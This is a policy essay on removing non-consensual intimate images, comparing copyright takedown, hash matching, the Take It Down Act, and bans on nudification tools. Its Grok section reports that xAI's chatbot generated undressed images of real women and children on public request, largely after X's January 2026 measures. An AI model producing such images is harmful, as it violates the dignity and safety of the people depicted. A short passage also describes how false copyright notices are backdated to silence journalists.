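NCMEC's analysts can usually tell from a picture that it shows the abuse of a child, and no permission could make it lawful. Their decision therefore holds for every copy on every site. An intimate picture of an adult is different, because the image doesn't show whether she consented, and her consent may cover one site but not another. A woman may sell a photograph on OnlyFans and object when a stranger posts it on Reddit. The two files can be identical, with the same hash, but only the Reddit copy is NCII.

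A hash on StopNCII's list records that somebody objects to a picture, but nobody has yet decided whether she is right or whether she is the person in it. SWGfL explains that when a partner site finds a match, it sends the picture to its own moderators, who apply the site's rules. A site that bans all nudity can remove the picture without considering consent, but one that allows adult material still has to decide whether the person pictured consented, which is what made these reports slow in the first place. A hash from someone who says she is in the picture is a strong hint that she did not.

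Licences cause the same difficulty in copyright. Athos, a company with a library of classic Mexican and Latin American films, sued YouTube after sending it notices about pirated copies. Athos argued that each notice gave YouTube a hash it could use to find the remaining copies, so YouTube knew about them and had to remove them too. A federal appeals court disagreed. Maslonka (2026) explains in *YouTube, Safe-Harbors, and the Future of Platform Liability* that YouTube's tools can't tell a pirated copy from a licensed one or from a lawful use of a clip. The tools could find possible infringements, but YouTube would still have had to judge each one.

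For intimate images, lawmakers have been more willing to let the first decision cover later copies. The Take It Down Act requires a platform that receives a valid request to also make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies. The FTC's *TIDA Stakeholder Letter* only advises platforms to use hashes to stop the picture from coming back.

Britain expects more, and in May Ofcom's *Detecting intimate image abuse* (2026) recommended that certain services use hash matching for these images. A minister then told Parliament that services should prevent repeat uploads "rather than relying on case-by-case takedown" (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Platforms were to have measures in place by 30 September 2026. According to SWGfL, any platform that doesn't use hash matching must be able to show that its alternative works.

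Even a compulsory system can only catch files that are already on a list. Somebody has to find a new photograph, or a picture that an AI model has just generated, before it can be listed. A sufficiently altered copy can fall outside the matching threshold, and even a tiny change to a file of model weights gives it a new exact hash.

The X experiment is an awkward case for the recognition view. Qiwei and colleagues generated the pictures for the study, so no outside list could have contained them, yet X quickly removed every picture in the copyright group. A defender of the view could answer that X did not have to decide whether a picture was infringing, because the sender had already declared on the copyright form that it was. But a stranger's declaration is much weaker evidence than three reviews by trained analysts. If X accepted it, the pictures may have come down quickly because nobody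 had judged them.

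## The view that fast removal is fast because nobody checks

X removed pictures after copyright complaints from claimants whom Qiwei and colleagues had invented. Critics of notice and takedown think the system normally works this way. They argue that copyright removal is fast because the host doesn't check whether the complaint is true, so lawful material disappears as quickly as unlawful material.

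This view rests on the same incentives as the liability view. Most terms of service let the host remove whatever it likes, so uploaders can rarely sue over a wrongful removal, and checking a complaint costs the host money and earns it nothing. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, says a copyright notice "can cause lawful speech to disappear almost immediately". The Center for Democracy and Technology, a similar group in Washington, shares this worry. *Why There Is No Due Process Online* (2019), on the legal blog Balkinization, describes hosts as having a "rational bias towards over-removal", meaning they tend to remove lawful material in response to mistaken or abusive complaints.

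Daphne Keller, a Stanford scholar and former Google lawyer, has collected the studies that test this claim. In her list, published by the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2021), she suggests that small companies that can't afford lawyers may be especially likely to delete on request. Most of the studies concern copyright, probably because far more data exists about copyright removals. People who fear over-removal of intimate images are therefore reasoning mostly by analogy from copyright.

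Deleting without checking also produces good statistics. The Balkinization article criticises the European Commission for treating rising removal rates as evidence of progress. A host that deletes every reported item within an hour scores perfectly on both speed and removal rate, no matter how many of the reports were false.

Skipping the check doesn't make removal fast by itself. A host that doesn't read complaints can either delete everything people report or ignore it all. X deleted the pictures reported for copyright and ignored the rest. A host that doesn't check will make whichever mistake exposes it to less liability, so this view depends on the liability view. This view also fits hash matching badly, because NCMEC's analysts check the file before any host sees it.

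### What Urban and colleagues found

*Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (Urban, Karaganis and Schofield, 2016), the main measurement, is now ten years old and reports three studies. The first used confidential interviews with hosts, copyright owners and the firms that send notices for them (WILMap, *DMCA Classic, DMCA Turbo*, 2016). Many hosts received few notices and read them by hand, while the largest received so many that they relied on software. Some hosts admitted removing material even when they doubted the claim, because they feared liability.

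The second study sampled about 1,800 of the 108 million requests that Google Search received over six months in 2013, according to Copyright Evidence's *Karaganis and Urban (2015)*. The researchers judged 28 per cent of the sample questionable. The margin of error for a sample that size is about two percentage points either way, so the result implies roughly 30 million questionable requests in those six months.

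TorrentFreak's *28% of Piracy Takedown Requests Are "Questionable"* explains that "questionable" covers several kinds of problem. Some requests were badly formatted, and others used a copyright notice for a complaint that had nothing to do with copyright. Some concerned possible fair use, the legal right to use copyrighted material without permission for purposes such as criticism or news. Others pointed to sites that had already shut down, and removing a link to a dead site harms nobody. By a stricter definition, which counts only requests where the reported page plainly did not match the work named, about 4 per cent were faulty, which would be some 4.5 million.

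The third study looked at requests to Google's image search, where individuals send more of the notices. About 70 per cent of the requests raised serious doubts. One person had sent more than half of the sample, but more than a third of the rest were also doubtful. According to Copyright Evidence, flawed requests from software mostly misidentified the work, while those from small senders mostly rested on weak claims. Karaganis told TorrentFreak that people make more mistakes than software on average, and that the problem with automation is that it produces too many requests for people to review. Spending one minute on each of the 108 million requests would take 1.8 million hours, or about 1,800 people working full-time for the whole six months.

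*Google Funded Study Concludes Google Needs More Legal Protection*, from Nova Southeastern University, objects to headlines saying that almost 30 per cent of all takedown requests are faulty, because the sample came from Lumen, a public archive made up mostly of notices sent to Google. The objection is fair, and we can't assume that the figure applies to Etsy or X, or that it still holds for Google.

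Newer figures come mainly from YouTube's Content ID, which matches files and doesn't depend on notices. In 2025 uploaders won disputes over about 8.5 million mistaken claims, a third of one per cent of all claims. Arnórsson and colleagues found a far higher error rate, but theirs is a share of lawful test uploads, some chosen because they were hard cases, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. Still, a low dispute rate doesn't prove that the claims are accurate, because many wronged uploaders may never object.

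### The counter-notice and its waiting period

In principle, an uploader has a simple remedy if a host wrongly removes her video after a copyright notice. She sends a counter-notice with her name, address and telephone number, swears under penalty of perjury that she believes the removal was a mistake, and agrees that a federal court may hear a suit against her. EFF's *Copyright and DMCA Best Practices for Fediverse Operators* (2026), a guide for people who run small independent social networks, advises the host to forward the counter-notice to the complainant and warn that the video will return in 10 business days. The host then restores it within 10 to 14 business days, unless the complainant has taken legal action against her.

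People rarely use the counter-notice procedure, according to Plagiarism Today's *How the Copyright Claims Board Counters DMCA Counternotices*, and often ignore it even when they feel wrongly targeted. This is unsurprising, because an anonymous critic who uses it has to give her name and address to the person she criticised and risk a lawsuit for statutory damages. She must also swear to more than the complainant does. A video removed in an hour takes at least two weeks to restore, which is too long for most news.

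The Copyright Claims Board, a small-claims tribunal, has made it easier to stop material from being restored after a counter-notice. Filing an infringement claim there blocks restoration as a federal lawsuit would, and costs much less. A copyright claimant can't sue in federal court over an American work until the Copyright Office has registered it or refused to, but can file with the Board after applying for registration.

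The U.S. Copyright Office's *CASE Act Report* (2026) describes an increase in claims that plainly break the Copyright Claims Board's rules and may exist only to keep material offline. Some claimants only quote the host's statement that it needs to see a legal filing. A technology industry group proposed that a claim should block restoration only once the Board's staff have found it valid. Copyright owners replied that this review usually takes longer than the 10 to 14 days available. The Office agreed that infringing material might stay up for weeks or months under that proposal, and left the rule unchanged for now.

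Trendacosta (2026), in *A New Tactic for Copyright Trolls Emerges*, published by EFF on 1 December, calls the Board a "pseudo-court" and treats it as part of a new attack on free expression through copyright. (A copyright troll makes money by threatening people with copyright claims.) She explains that in theory the accused person can opt out, which forces the other side to go to a real court or give up. In practice, the accused person has to receive the papers and understand them first. They have 60 days to opt out, and if they ignore the case, the Board can rule without them and award up to $30,000.

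The U.S. Copyright Office concedes that some people may lose by default at the Copyright Claims Board because they weren't properly served or didn't take an unfamiliar tribunal seriously. But it says that abuse of the Board "has not been significant". The Board had issued only 43 final determinations by the end of 2025, which is few compared with the volume of takedown notices, though a claim can keep a video offline without ever reaching a determination.

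### Why false notices go unpunished

Congress expected some people to abuse the system, so Section 512(f) makes anyone who knowingly makes a material misrepresentation in a notice or counter-notice liable for the damages it causes, including legal fees. Eric Goldman, a law professor who has followed these suits for years, writes in *It Takes a Default Judgment to Win a 17 USC 512(f) Case* that the remedy "has failed terribly in the field". He blames the Ninth Circuit's 2004 decision in *Rossi*, which requires the victim to show that the sender did not honestly believe the notice. Hardly anyone can prove that without an incriminating email, and a victim usually sees the sender's emails only if the suit survives long enough.

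The best-known attempt is *Lenz v. Universal*. In 2007 Stephanie Lenz posted a 29-second video of her toddler dancing to a Prince song, and Universal had YouTube remove it. With EFF's help she sued under Section 512(f), and in 2015 the Ninth Circuit ruled that a copyright owner must consider fair use before sending a notice. But the court required only an honest belief that the use wasn't fair, even if that belief was unreasonable. Goldman predicted that a sender would escape liability by testifying that he had thought about fair use and decided it probably didn't apply.

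A Massachusetts court supported his view in August 2026. Channel 781, a group of volunteer journalists in Waltham, had posted clips from recordings of local government meetings. Waltham Community Access Corporation, the contractor that films the meetings for the city's public access channel, sent YouTube three notices about 15 of the clips in September 2023. YouTube removed those clips and disabled the group's account days before a local election. Even if the journalists had sent a counter-notice the same day, the 10-business-day wait would have kept the clips offline until after the vote.

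The group sued under Section 512(f) and lost. The contractor's employee had read an email about fair use, watched a YouTube video on the subject and reported only the clips without commentary. Goldman's *A 512(f) Case Survived a Motion to Dismiss. Guess What Happened Next* quotes the judge's conclusion that the analysis "may have been deficient" but that the employee had not deliberately ignored fair use. The group alleged that the contractor wanted to censor it, but the judge considered this irrelevant.

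EFF, which represented the journalists, points out that the notices came soon after the journalists posted a campaign statement by the mayor that the contractor had accidentally put online. The judge wrote that the court might have reached the opposite conclusion on fair use. EFF plans to appeal, and a higher court could require the belief to be reasonable.

Other courts have narrowed the remedy further. Goldman reports a September 2026 ruling that Section 512(f) offers only money, so a victim can't use it to get an order stopping further notices. In another case that month, an Oregon court let an artist pursue a claim that a competitor had lied to Etsy and Shopify, but held that Section 512(f) displaced her separate state-law claim for lost business. Victims sometimes win. One company won at trial and again on appeal, and WordPress's owner won about $25,000 from a campaigner who had used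 a notice to remove a student journalist's interview with him and who never came to court to defend himself.

People who deliberately send false notices have little to fear from any of this. Citizen Lab's *Inside the Fake Copyright Racket Silencing News Outlets* (2026) describes one method. Someone who wants a news report removed copies it to a new website, backdates the copy and reports the journalist's version as the infringing one. A reviewer who compares the dates will conclude that the copy is the original. The Citizen Lab researcher Alberto Fittarelli calls this "almost trivial" to do, and few people notice it because the report just disappears. False complaints are also sold commercially. In 2023 journalists who had obtained internal documents from the Spanish firm Eliminalia reported that it used false copyright complaints to clean up its clients' reputations.

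### Safeguards in the Take It Down Act

The Take It Down Act has weaker safeguards than Section 512. A person who reports an intimate image must sign the request, point to the picture, give contact details and briefly state a good-faith belief that it was published without consent. Nobody has to swear to anything, and the Act has no special penalty for lying. The platform needn't notify the uploader, who has no legal right to a counter-notice. The FTC can pursue a platform for missing the 48-hour deadline but not for deleting a lawful picture.

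| System | Check before removal | Uploader's remedy | Sanction for a false complaint | Host's risk if it removes lawful material |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 512 notice | Host checks the form | Counter-notice, then at least 10 business days | Damages if the sender knew it was false | Almost none |
| Take It Down Act request | Host has 48 hours to assess it | Whatever appeal the platform offers | None in the Act | Almost none |
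| NCMEC hash list | Analysts view each image at least three times | Whatever appeal the company offers | Doesn't arise, because analysts make the list | Almost none |
| StopNCII hash | Partner's moderators view the match | Whatever appeal the partner offers | None specific to the service | Almost none |

The Center for Democracy and Technology, with EFF and other groups, warned senators about the missing safeguards in 2025. Their objection is harder to dismiss as a standard civil libertarian complaint because the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, a victims' organisation that had long campaigned for a federal crime of image abuse, raised it too when Congress passed the Act. The Initiative welcomed the criminal penalties but feared that false reports could swamp platforms trying to find the genuine ones, and that platforms friendly with the government would feel free to ignore victims.

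Section 512's safeguards would not suit victims of image abuse, however. An uploader could send a counter-notice and have the picture restored in two weeks unless the victim went to court, and an abusive former partner would probably try this. The procedure would also give him the victim's contact details. It would be better to have a trained reviewer quickly recheck the decision while the picture stays offline.

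### When mistakes are worth making

Supporters of quick removal have a serious reply. Removing a private nude picture by mistake does the uploader very little harm, while leaving one up can lose a woman her job or put her in danger. A system for intimate images should therefore tolerate more wrongful removals than a system for films or news.

Some simple algebra makes the reply more precise. Let q be the chance that a complaint is true, U the harm of leaving the item up if it is, and W the harm of removing the item if the complaint is false. Removal does less expected harm when q × U is greater than (1 − q) × W, which means:

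**remove the item if q > W ÷ (U + W)**

| Reported item | U | W | Remove if the chance that the complaint is true exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private nude picture | 50 | 1 | 2% |
| Picture that an adult performer sells | 50 | 10 | 17% |
| News picture containing nudity | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| Council clip reported for copyright before an election | 1 | 20 | 95% |

The weights are invented, and people will disagree about them. But almost any plausible weights give a very low threshold for a private nude picture, so the reply is sound. The host should remove the picture even if it thinks the complaint is probably false.

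The threshold doesn't protect the system from abuse, though. If a site receives 100 genuine reports a week and someone uses software to send it 10,000 false ones, the chance that any given report is true falls to about 1 per cent. That is below even the 2 per cent threshold, so the site can no longer act sensibly without checking. The reply therefore works only while enough complaints are honest, and a penalty for false complaints would protect victims as well as uploaders.

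Journalism is a harder case for the reply. The Waltham clips were a copyright matter, and the balance there favored leaving them up, since a few minutes of a public meeting have almost no commercial value and voters needed to see them before the election. But some news pictures contain nudity. The Abu Ghraib photographs, which showed American soldiers abusing naked prisoners in Iraq, were published without the prisoners' consent. A prisoner who asked a platform to remove one would be telling the truth, so even a perfect check on honesty wouldn't settle whether to remove it. The criminal part of the Act doesn't cover authentic images of public concern, but the removal duty has no such exception. A platform could blur the prisoner's body and face and preserve most of the evidence, but software that deletes whatever people report can't do that.

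The problem with consensual adult work is mostly false complaints. A performer's pictures are her income, and a stalker or competitor could report them in her name. Each deletion might cost her a few days' sales, and losing an account could end her business. But checking is fairly easy here, because sites that sell such pictures usually hold the performer's identity documents and contact details. A reviewer could ask her within the 48 hours whether she sent the complaint. A general social network has no such records and would probably delete the picture.

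Political satire is the hardest of the three. In July 2025 the cartoon series *South Park* broadcast a realistic AI-generated sequence of a naked President Trump, who had told Congress that March that he would use the Take It Down Act for himself. The Act covers a fake only if a reasonable viewer couldn't tell it from an authentic picture, so it presumably doesn't cover the *South Park* sequence, which includes a talking penis. But a moderator who sees a ten-second clip on a social network has to judge it quickly and without context, and faces a penalty only for leaving it up.

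Exempting pictures of politicians would leave women in politics, who are frequent targets of pornographic fakes, without protection. A safer rule would require platforms to have a person review any complaint involving a public official and to let the uploader appeal. This would delay a small number of removals, including some of genuine abuse.

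## The view that removal comes too late and the makers of the tools should be regulated

Someone who posts a fake nude can generate another within minutes, however quickly the host deletes the first. Some researchers therefore think lawmakers rely too heavily on removal and should put duties on the companies that supply the tools for making such images.

Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole*, compare present policy to the game. A platform takes down one image, model or app, and another soon replaces it. They expect this to continue as long as the law deals with single items, because a whole industry contributes to each picture. They mapped 11 kinds of technology involved, using more than a hundred reports, news articles and technical documents. The table uses their grouping and adds findings from investigations they cite.

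| Part in the abuse | Technologies | What investigators found |
|---|---|---|
| Making the pictures | Training data, AI models, and the apps and sites that run them | One early app could not produce nude men, because its developers had trained it only on pictures of women |
| Distributing them | Social networks, messaging services and dedicated sites | Eleven sites carried fakes of 26 members of Congress, 25 of them women |
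| Helping people find the tools | Forums, search engines, advertising platforms, app stores | The Apple and Google stores offered dozens of undressing apps, with 705 million downloads in all |
| Technical support | Developer platforms, web hosting and sign-in services | Amazon or Cloudflare served 62 of 85 undressing sites |
| Payment | Card companies and other payment services | The sites earn an estimated $36 million a year |

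Several of these businesses, including Amazon and the card companies, are large and easy to find, and they cannot ignore a removal notice. The operator of a nudification site, which turns a picture of a clothed person into a fake nude, may be anonymous and abroad, where he can ignore one. In 2025, 47 state attorneys general asked search engines and payment companies to stop helping such sites.

US law on intimate deepfakes mostly targets people other than the toolmakers. Ding and colleagues read 63 state laws on the subject and found only five that explicitly covered technology companies. Nearly all the rest punish individuals who make, request or share deepfakes. The federal Take It Down Act covers platforms, but only as hosts of what people post.

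The Berkman Klein Center finds the same gap in its white paper. The Act makes it a crime to publish NCII but not to create it, and its removal duty does not clearly reach an AI company that hosts no posts. The Center recommends compulsory safeguards for AI developers, duties on the companies that host deepfake models or process the payments, and a ban on nudification apps. It also wants faster removal, so it sees regulation of the tools as an addition to notice and takedown.

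### Grok in the winter of 2025–26

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and people on X can use it in public threads. In December 2025 xAI added image editing. A user could then reply to a woman's photograph and ask Grok to undress her or put her in a bikini, and the result would appear in the same thread.

Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, explain how this differed from earlier abuse. Abusers previously had to find a tool, upload a picture, generate the fake in private and then post it somewhere. On X, one public reply replaced all these steps, and the victim's photograph was often already on the site.

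Estimates of the scale depend on what people counted. Bloomberg put the rate at more than 6,700 undressed images an hour. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, studied the first 11 days and estimated that about 65 per cent of Grok's pictures, or 3 million, were photorealistic and sexualised, including about 23,000 of children, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026). These figures imply about 4.6 million pictures in all, too many for people to have looked at individually, so the Center's totals are projections. A sexualised picture is also not always NCII, since the person in it may be invented or may have requested the picture.

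Even so, the figures show why removal alone looked hopeless. Three million pictures in 11 days is about 190 a minute. At that rate, Grok would have made almost 550,000 more in the 48 hours that the Take It Down Act gives platforms to remove one.

X responded on 9 January 2026 by restricting Grok's image generation on X to paying subscribers, but journalists found that non-subscribers could still use the same model through xAI's website and app. On 14 January X announced technical measures to stop Grok from editing real people into revealing clothing. The European Commission opened a formal investigation under the Digital Services Act, the EU law on online platforms. Apple threatened to remove Grok from its App Store, according to a letter NBC News reported in April.

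Fontana and colleagues asked X for research data and were refused, so they used ten accounts to sample Grok's public replies at random times between 19 February and 27 March 2026. They collected 2 million conversations and examined the 50,041 in which Grok had made a picture that they could still retrieve. An AI model flagged 2,643 of these as likely abuse, and a researcher checked each one and confirmed 1,526. In 57 of the confirmed cases, the user claimed to be the person in the picture. The other 1,469 are 2.94 per cent of the 50,041 conversations examined.

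The abuse therefore continued after X's January measures. This study cannot show whether the measures reduced it, because the researchers had no comparable data from before. The Center's 65 per cent is not a suitable baseline because it covers all sexualised pictures, while Fontana and colleagues counted only the requests Grok fulfilled for intimate pictures of real people. They also saw only public threads, so they missed any pictures made in private.

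About 81 per cent of the people targeted appeared to be women or girls. The researchers' software classed 23 per cent as private individuals, but this is a rough estimate because the software identified people's public roles correctly only about half the time. The data on users are more reliable and perhaps more useful. The 1,526 requests came from 839 accounts, and nine accounts made a fifth of them. If X had closed every account after its first request, it would have prevented 687 requests, or 45 per cent, unless the users had opened new accounts. Section 512 already requires hosts to adopt a policy on repeat infringers. A similar rule for abusive requests would cost little and would not depend on a victim's report.

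In March 2026 three anonymous plaintiffs filed a class action against xAI, arguing that its systems had made the pictures of them and that users had not simply uploaded them. If a court accepts this, Section 230 may not protect the company. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, has set aside more than half a billion dollars for possible losses from this and other litigation, according to Minnesota's lawyers. xAI has also started suing users it accuses of evading Grok's safeguards.

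### Bans on nudification tools

The EU ban began to apply on 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). The amended AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, forbids anyone to sell, put into service or use an AI system that makes realistic intimate pictures, video or audio of an identifiable person without their explicit consent. A companion clause covers child sexual abuse material. A company that breaks the ban risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026).

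The ban also covers general image generators, which could make such pictures though they were built for other purposes. A provider can keep selling one if it has adequate technical safeguards, such as safe prompt design or abuse detection, according to Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*. What counts as adequate is still unsettled, and the Commission is consulting on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026). Enforcement has hardly begun. On 3 December, nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026).

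Britain has so far focused on the person who makes the picture. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made it a crime to create intimate deepfakes, so the woman's former boyfriend could break the law without posting anything. The Berkman Klein Center's 2026 white paper describes a British ban on nudification apps as a proposal. It also mentions an amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill that would give platforms 48 hours to remove reported images, as in the United States.

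Minnesota passed the first US ban aimed at the tools after a man used photographs from social media to make sexual pictures of more than 80 women he knew. Three of the women testified to the legislature, and their testimony shows how little removal can do in such a case. One had never taken a nude picture of herself, so she had no original to hash and no copyright to claim. Another doesn't know where the pictures are, so she can't tell any host what to delete.

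The law, which the governor signed on 7 May 2026, forbids anyone who owns or controls a website, app or program to let users "nudify" a picture of an identifiable person. Nudifying means showing an intimate part that the original did not show, realistically enough for a reasonable person to believe it belongs to that individual. The law also bans advertising for such tools, and each violation can bring a civil penalty of up to $500,000 (The Next Web, 2026). Victims can also sue for damages. Only one of the 198 lawmakers who voted opposed the law.

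xAI sued on 27 July, five days before the law took effect, claiming that it violates the First Amendment, the US constitutional guarantee of free speech. The Justice Department filed in support of the company, according to Constantin (2026), in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*. A federal judge twice refused to block the law, mainly because xAI had waited almost three months to sue, which made its claim of urgent harm hard to believe. He also wrote that the public interest "tips steeply in favor of the State", according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026). xAI appealed. On 2 October the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, put the law on hold while the lawsuit continues, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos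 in XAI lawsuit* (2026). Its order was one sentence long and gave no reasons, as Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026) reported.

### Definitions, lawful uses and free speech

No court has yet decided whether Minnesota's ban violates the First Amendment. xAI accepts that the state has an interest in stopping these pictures but calls the law "an overbroad, content-based ban on free speech and the tools of visual expression". Minnesota replies that the speech belongs to xAI's users, that xAI could adjust its tool, and that a company challenging a whole law must show that the law's unconstitutional uses outweigh its legitimate ones.

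xAI has a point about breadth. Minnesota's definition of "nudify" does not mention consent, whereas the EU exempts pictures that the person has explicitly agreed to. An adult performer who wanted to edit her own clothed photograph into a realistic nude would fall within the Minnesota definition. A legislature could fix this with one more clause, though the company would then have to find out whether she had agreed, the same question that slows down reports of intimate images.

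The laws also differ in which tools they cover. Tennessee's law covers tools designed to make such material. Arkansas lets its attorney general sue the provider of a tool that has been used to make it, if the provider lacked reasonable safeguards. Ding and colleagues point out that a nudification app nobody has used yet might therefore be illegal in Tennessee but not in Arkansas. A test based on what a tool was designed for, however, may miss a general chatbot that millions of people use for other things.

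Minnesota tries to protect ordinary image-editing software by exempting products that need "the technical skill of a user" to make the fake. The exemption works for traditional photo editing software, but it will work less well as these programs add AI features that make the fake from a typed request. A safeguards rule like the EU's seems easier to maintain because it depends on what the provider does to prevent abuse, not on how hard the program is to use.

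Vague definitions would cause trouble even with a well-drafted law. Three of the Grok researchers independently labelled the same 200 conversations using the same instructions. They mostly agreed, but sometimes differed over whether a picture was intimate or showed a real person. A company would have to make those judgements automatically, and in Minnesota a mistake could cost it half a million dollars, so it would probably refuse any doubtful request.

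The Grok study gives a rough idea of how often such caution would block acceptable requests. The researcher who checked the 2,643 conversations flagged by the model rejected 1,117 of the flags, so a filter that blocked everything flagged would have wrongly refused about 2 per cent of all the picture conversations in the study. For most users that means losing one edited picture, a small harm compared with a fake nude posted in public. Artists and journalists who work with the human body would be refused more often, and they have a better reason to complain.

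### What happened after a major site closed

Regulating the industry around the pictures helps only if it reduces the abuse rather than moving it elsewhere. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2025) studies two events a week apart. On 28 April 2025 the House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act, which the president had already promised to sign. On 5 May the best-known site for sexual deepfakes, with more than 650,000 users, shut down, saying that a critical service provider had cut it off. Nobody has confirmed that the Act was the reason.

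The researchers followed three other forums for 48 weeks, from November 2024 to September 2025. One is a large anonymous message board with a section where people request sexual pictures. The researchers did not name the other two, which they call Website A and Website B. They forecast activity in each deepfake section using a synthetic control, a combination of ordinary pornography sections from the same forum that matched the deepfake section's activity before 28 April. The estimated effect is the difference between the forecast and the actual activity after that date.

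To see whether a gap was unusual, they repeated the calculation for each ordinary section as if the events had affected it. The p-value in the table is the share of sections whose activity departed at least as sharply from its forecast, relative to how well the forecast fit earlier. A small p-value suggests the change was more than ordinary fluctuation.

| Forum and section | Activity | Average weekly gap | p-value |
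|---|---|---|---|
| Message board, requests | Posts | +3,294 | 0.100 |
| Website A, deepfakes | Posts | +737 | 0.037 |
| Website A, deepfakes | New contributors | +111 | 0.037 |
| Website B, "AI-generated" | Posts | +103 | 0.020 |
| Website B, "AI-generated" | New contributors | +11 | 0.018 |
| Website B, "Fakes" | Posts | +17 | 0.535 |
| Website B, "Celebrities" | Posts | −65 | 0.167 |

Activity rose in most of the sections and did not clearly fall in any. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that users moved to other sites and that the law and the closure did not suppress the abuse. They also saw no sign that the forums were taking anything down.

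The evidence for a causal effect is weaker than it appears in the table. The message board had been offline from 14 to 25 April. With only ten sections to compare, the lowest possible p-value was 0.100. Activity on Website A began to rise in mid-March, before the House vote and around the time of a British compliance deadline. AI image tools also improved quickly during 2025, which could have increased activity in the deepfake sections without any law or closure, and ordinary pornography sections would not reflect this. On Website B, people may just have changed how they labelled their pictures.

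The timing also limits what the study shows about the Take It Down Act. Platforms had no duty to remove reported pictures until May 2026, eight months after the data end. The researchers therefore measured the effect of an approaching law, and that effect may well be small on forums whose operators expect nobody to enforce it.

Their study of the message board raises a harder problem for tool regulation. They read 1,000 opening posts from the request section and found that 86 per cent asked for a sexual fake of someone, often a girlfriend, wife, colleague or classmate. Other users then make and post the picture. A few members with a working generator can serve everyone else on a forum like this, so a ban might hardly slow it down even if it took the tools away from nearly all of its users. A ban would do more to stop a teenager who finds an undressing app through an advertisement and would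 not know where else to ask.

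## Whether copyright removal is really faster

All four explanations start from the X experiment, in which the company deleted every picture reported for copyright and none reported for nudity. If that result was a fluke or holds only on X, there is much less to explain, so it matters how Qiwei and colleagues obtained it and whether measurements from other sites agree.

### How the X experiment worked

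The researchers needed pictures that looked like real abuse but harmed nobody. They used an AI model to generate pictures of five nude women, and ran the faces through facial recognition and reverse image searches to check that none resembled a real person. They opened ten new X accounts, and each account posted all five pictures over two days with hashtags common on pornographic posts, for a total of 50 posts.

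Each invented woman also had her own account for filing complaints. The researchers reported the pictures on five of the posting accounts for nudity, 10 to 12 days after the posts went up. A week later they reported the pictures on the other five accounts for copyright. The nudity reports began "This is a photo of me", while the copyright reports began "I own the copyright to this photo" and included the legal statements that X required. The researchers sent a separate report for every post, hoping that X would judge each one independently.

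X removed the first picture reported for copyright after about 13 hours and the last within 25, with a mean of 20.3 hours. It did not even reply to the nudity reports in the 21 days the researchers watched them. X's written policy at the time was to immediately and permanently suspend people who posted such pictures.

The paper has circulated since 2024. According to the University of Michigan School of Information's *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online*, the paper was due to appear in October 2026 in the proceedings of a major social computing conference.

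### Weak points in the experiment

"25 out of 25" overstates the evidence. X removed all the pictures of each woman within minutes of each other, although five different accounts had posted them. Its staff or software probably handled the reports about each woman together, which would mean X made five decisions rather than 25.

The table gives the chance that every removal would fall in the copyright group if the type of complaint made no difference and X removed half of what people reported. That chance depends on how many separate decisions X made.

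| Separate decisions by X | Chance of this result by luck |
|---|---|
| 50, one per report | 1 in 126 trillion |
| 10, one per woman in each group | 1 in 252 |
| 2, one per group | 1 in 2 |

Ten decisions seems the most realistic number, and 1 in 252 is still convincing. The last row matters because the researchers sent the two kinds of report a week apart. If something changed at X in between, such as a software update or new moderators, its effect would look like the form's.

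The nudity reports were filed first. They were about a week old and still open when X deleted the copyright group, and X left them unanswered for another two weeks. A temporary backlog could explain a slow start, but probably not this further delay.

The identity check is a bigger problem. X's nudity form required an official document, and an invented woman has no genuine one. If X checked the documents, the nudity reports may have failed for a reason that would not stop a real victim. But X would probably have told a complainant that her document was unacceptable, since it asked for more information when the researchers tried a short copyright message.

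X can't have verified anything in the copyright reports either, since the women were invented and the researchers had picked even their street addresses at random. In a trial run, they put a visible watermark on the original picture, which should have made the ownership claim more believable, but X took just as long to remove the copy as it did without one.

The pictures averaged about eight views each in three weeks. A company that ranks nudity reports by how many people have seen the picture would have put these last, and it might react faster to a picture that is spreading. The women in the pictures were also all young and white, so the experiment can't show whether X treats other victims differently.

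Even so, in 2024 X removed nude pictures reported through its copyright form but not those reported through its nudity form.

### Copyright notices about intimate images sent to Google

X, a large American company, receives more than 150,000 copyright notices a year and has a routine for them, but many intimate pictures are on far smaller sites. *A Law of One's Own*, by Qiwei and colleagues, tracked up to 50 web addresses from each of 1,564 copyright notices about sexual images, 70,502 addresses in all. The notices came from Lumen, the public archive of takedown notices. Every day for four weeks in the summer of 2024, a program checked whether each page still loaded and whether Google still listed it.

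Survival analysis, which medical researchers use to estimate how long patients live when some are still alive at the end of a trial, let them estimate how long pages last without waiting for every page to vanish. The method takes each day separately, works out what share of the pages under observation survived it, and multiplies the daily shares:

**share still up after t days = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × … × (1 − dₜ/nₜ)**

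Here n is the number of pages under observation on a given day and d is the number that disappeared. If 2 of 100 pages disappear on the first day and 5 of 50 on the second, the estimate after two days is 0.98 × 0.90, or about 88 per cent.

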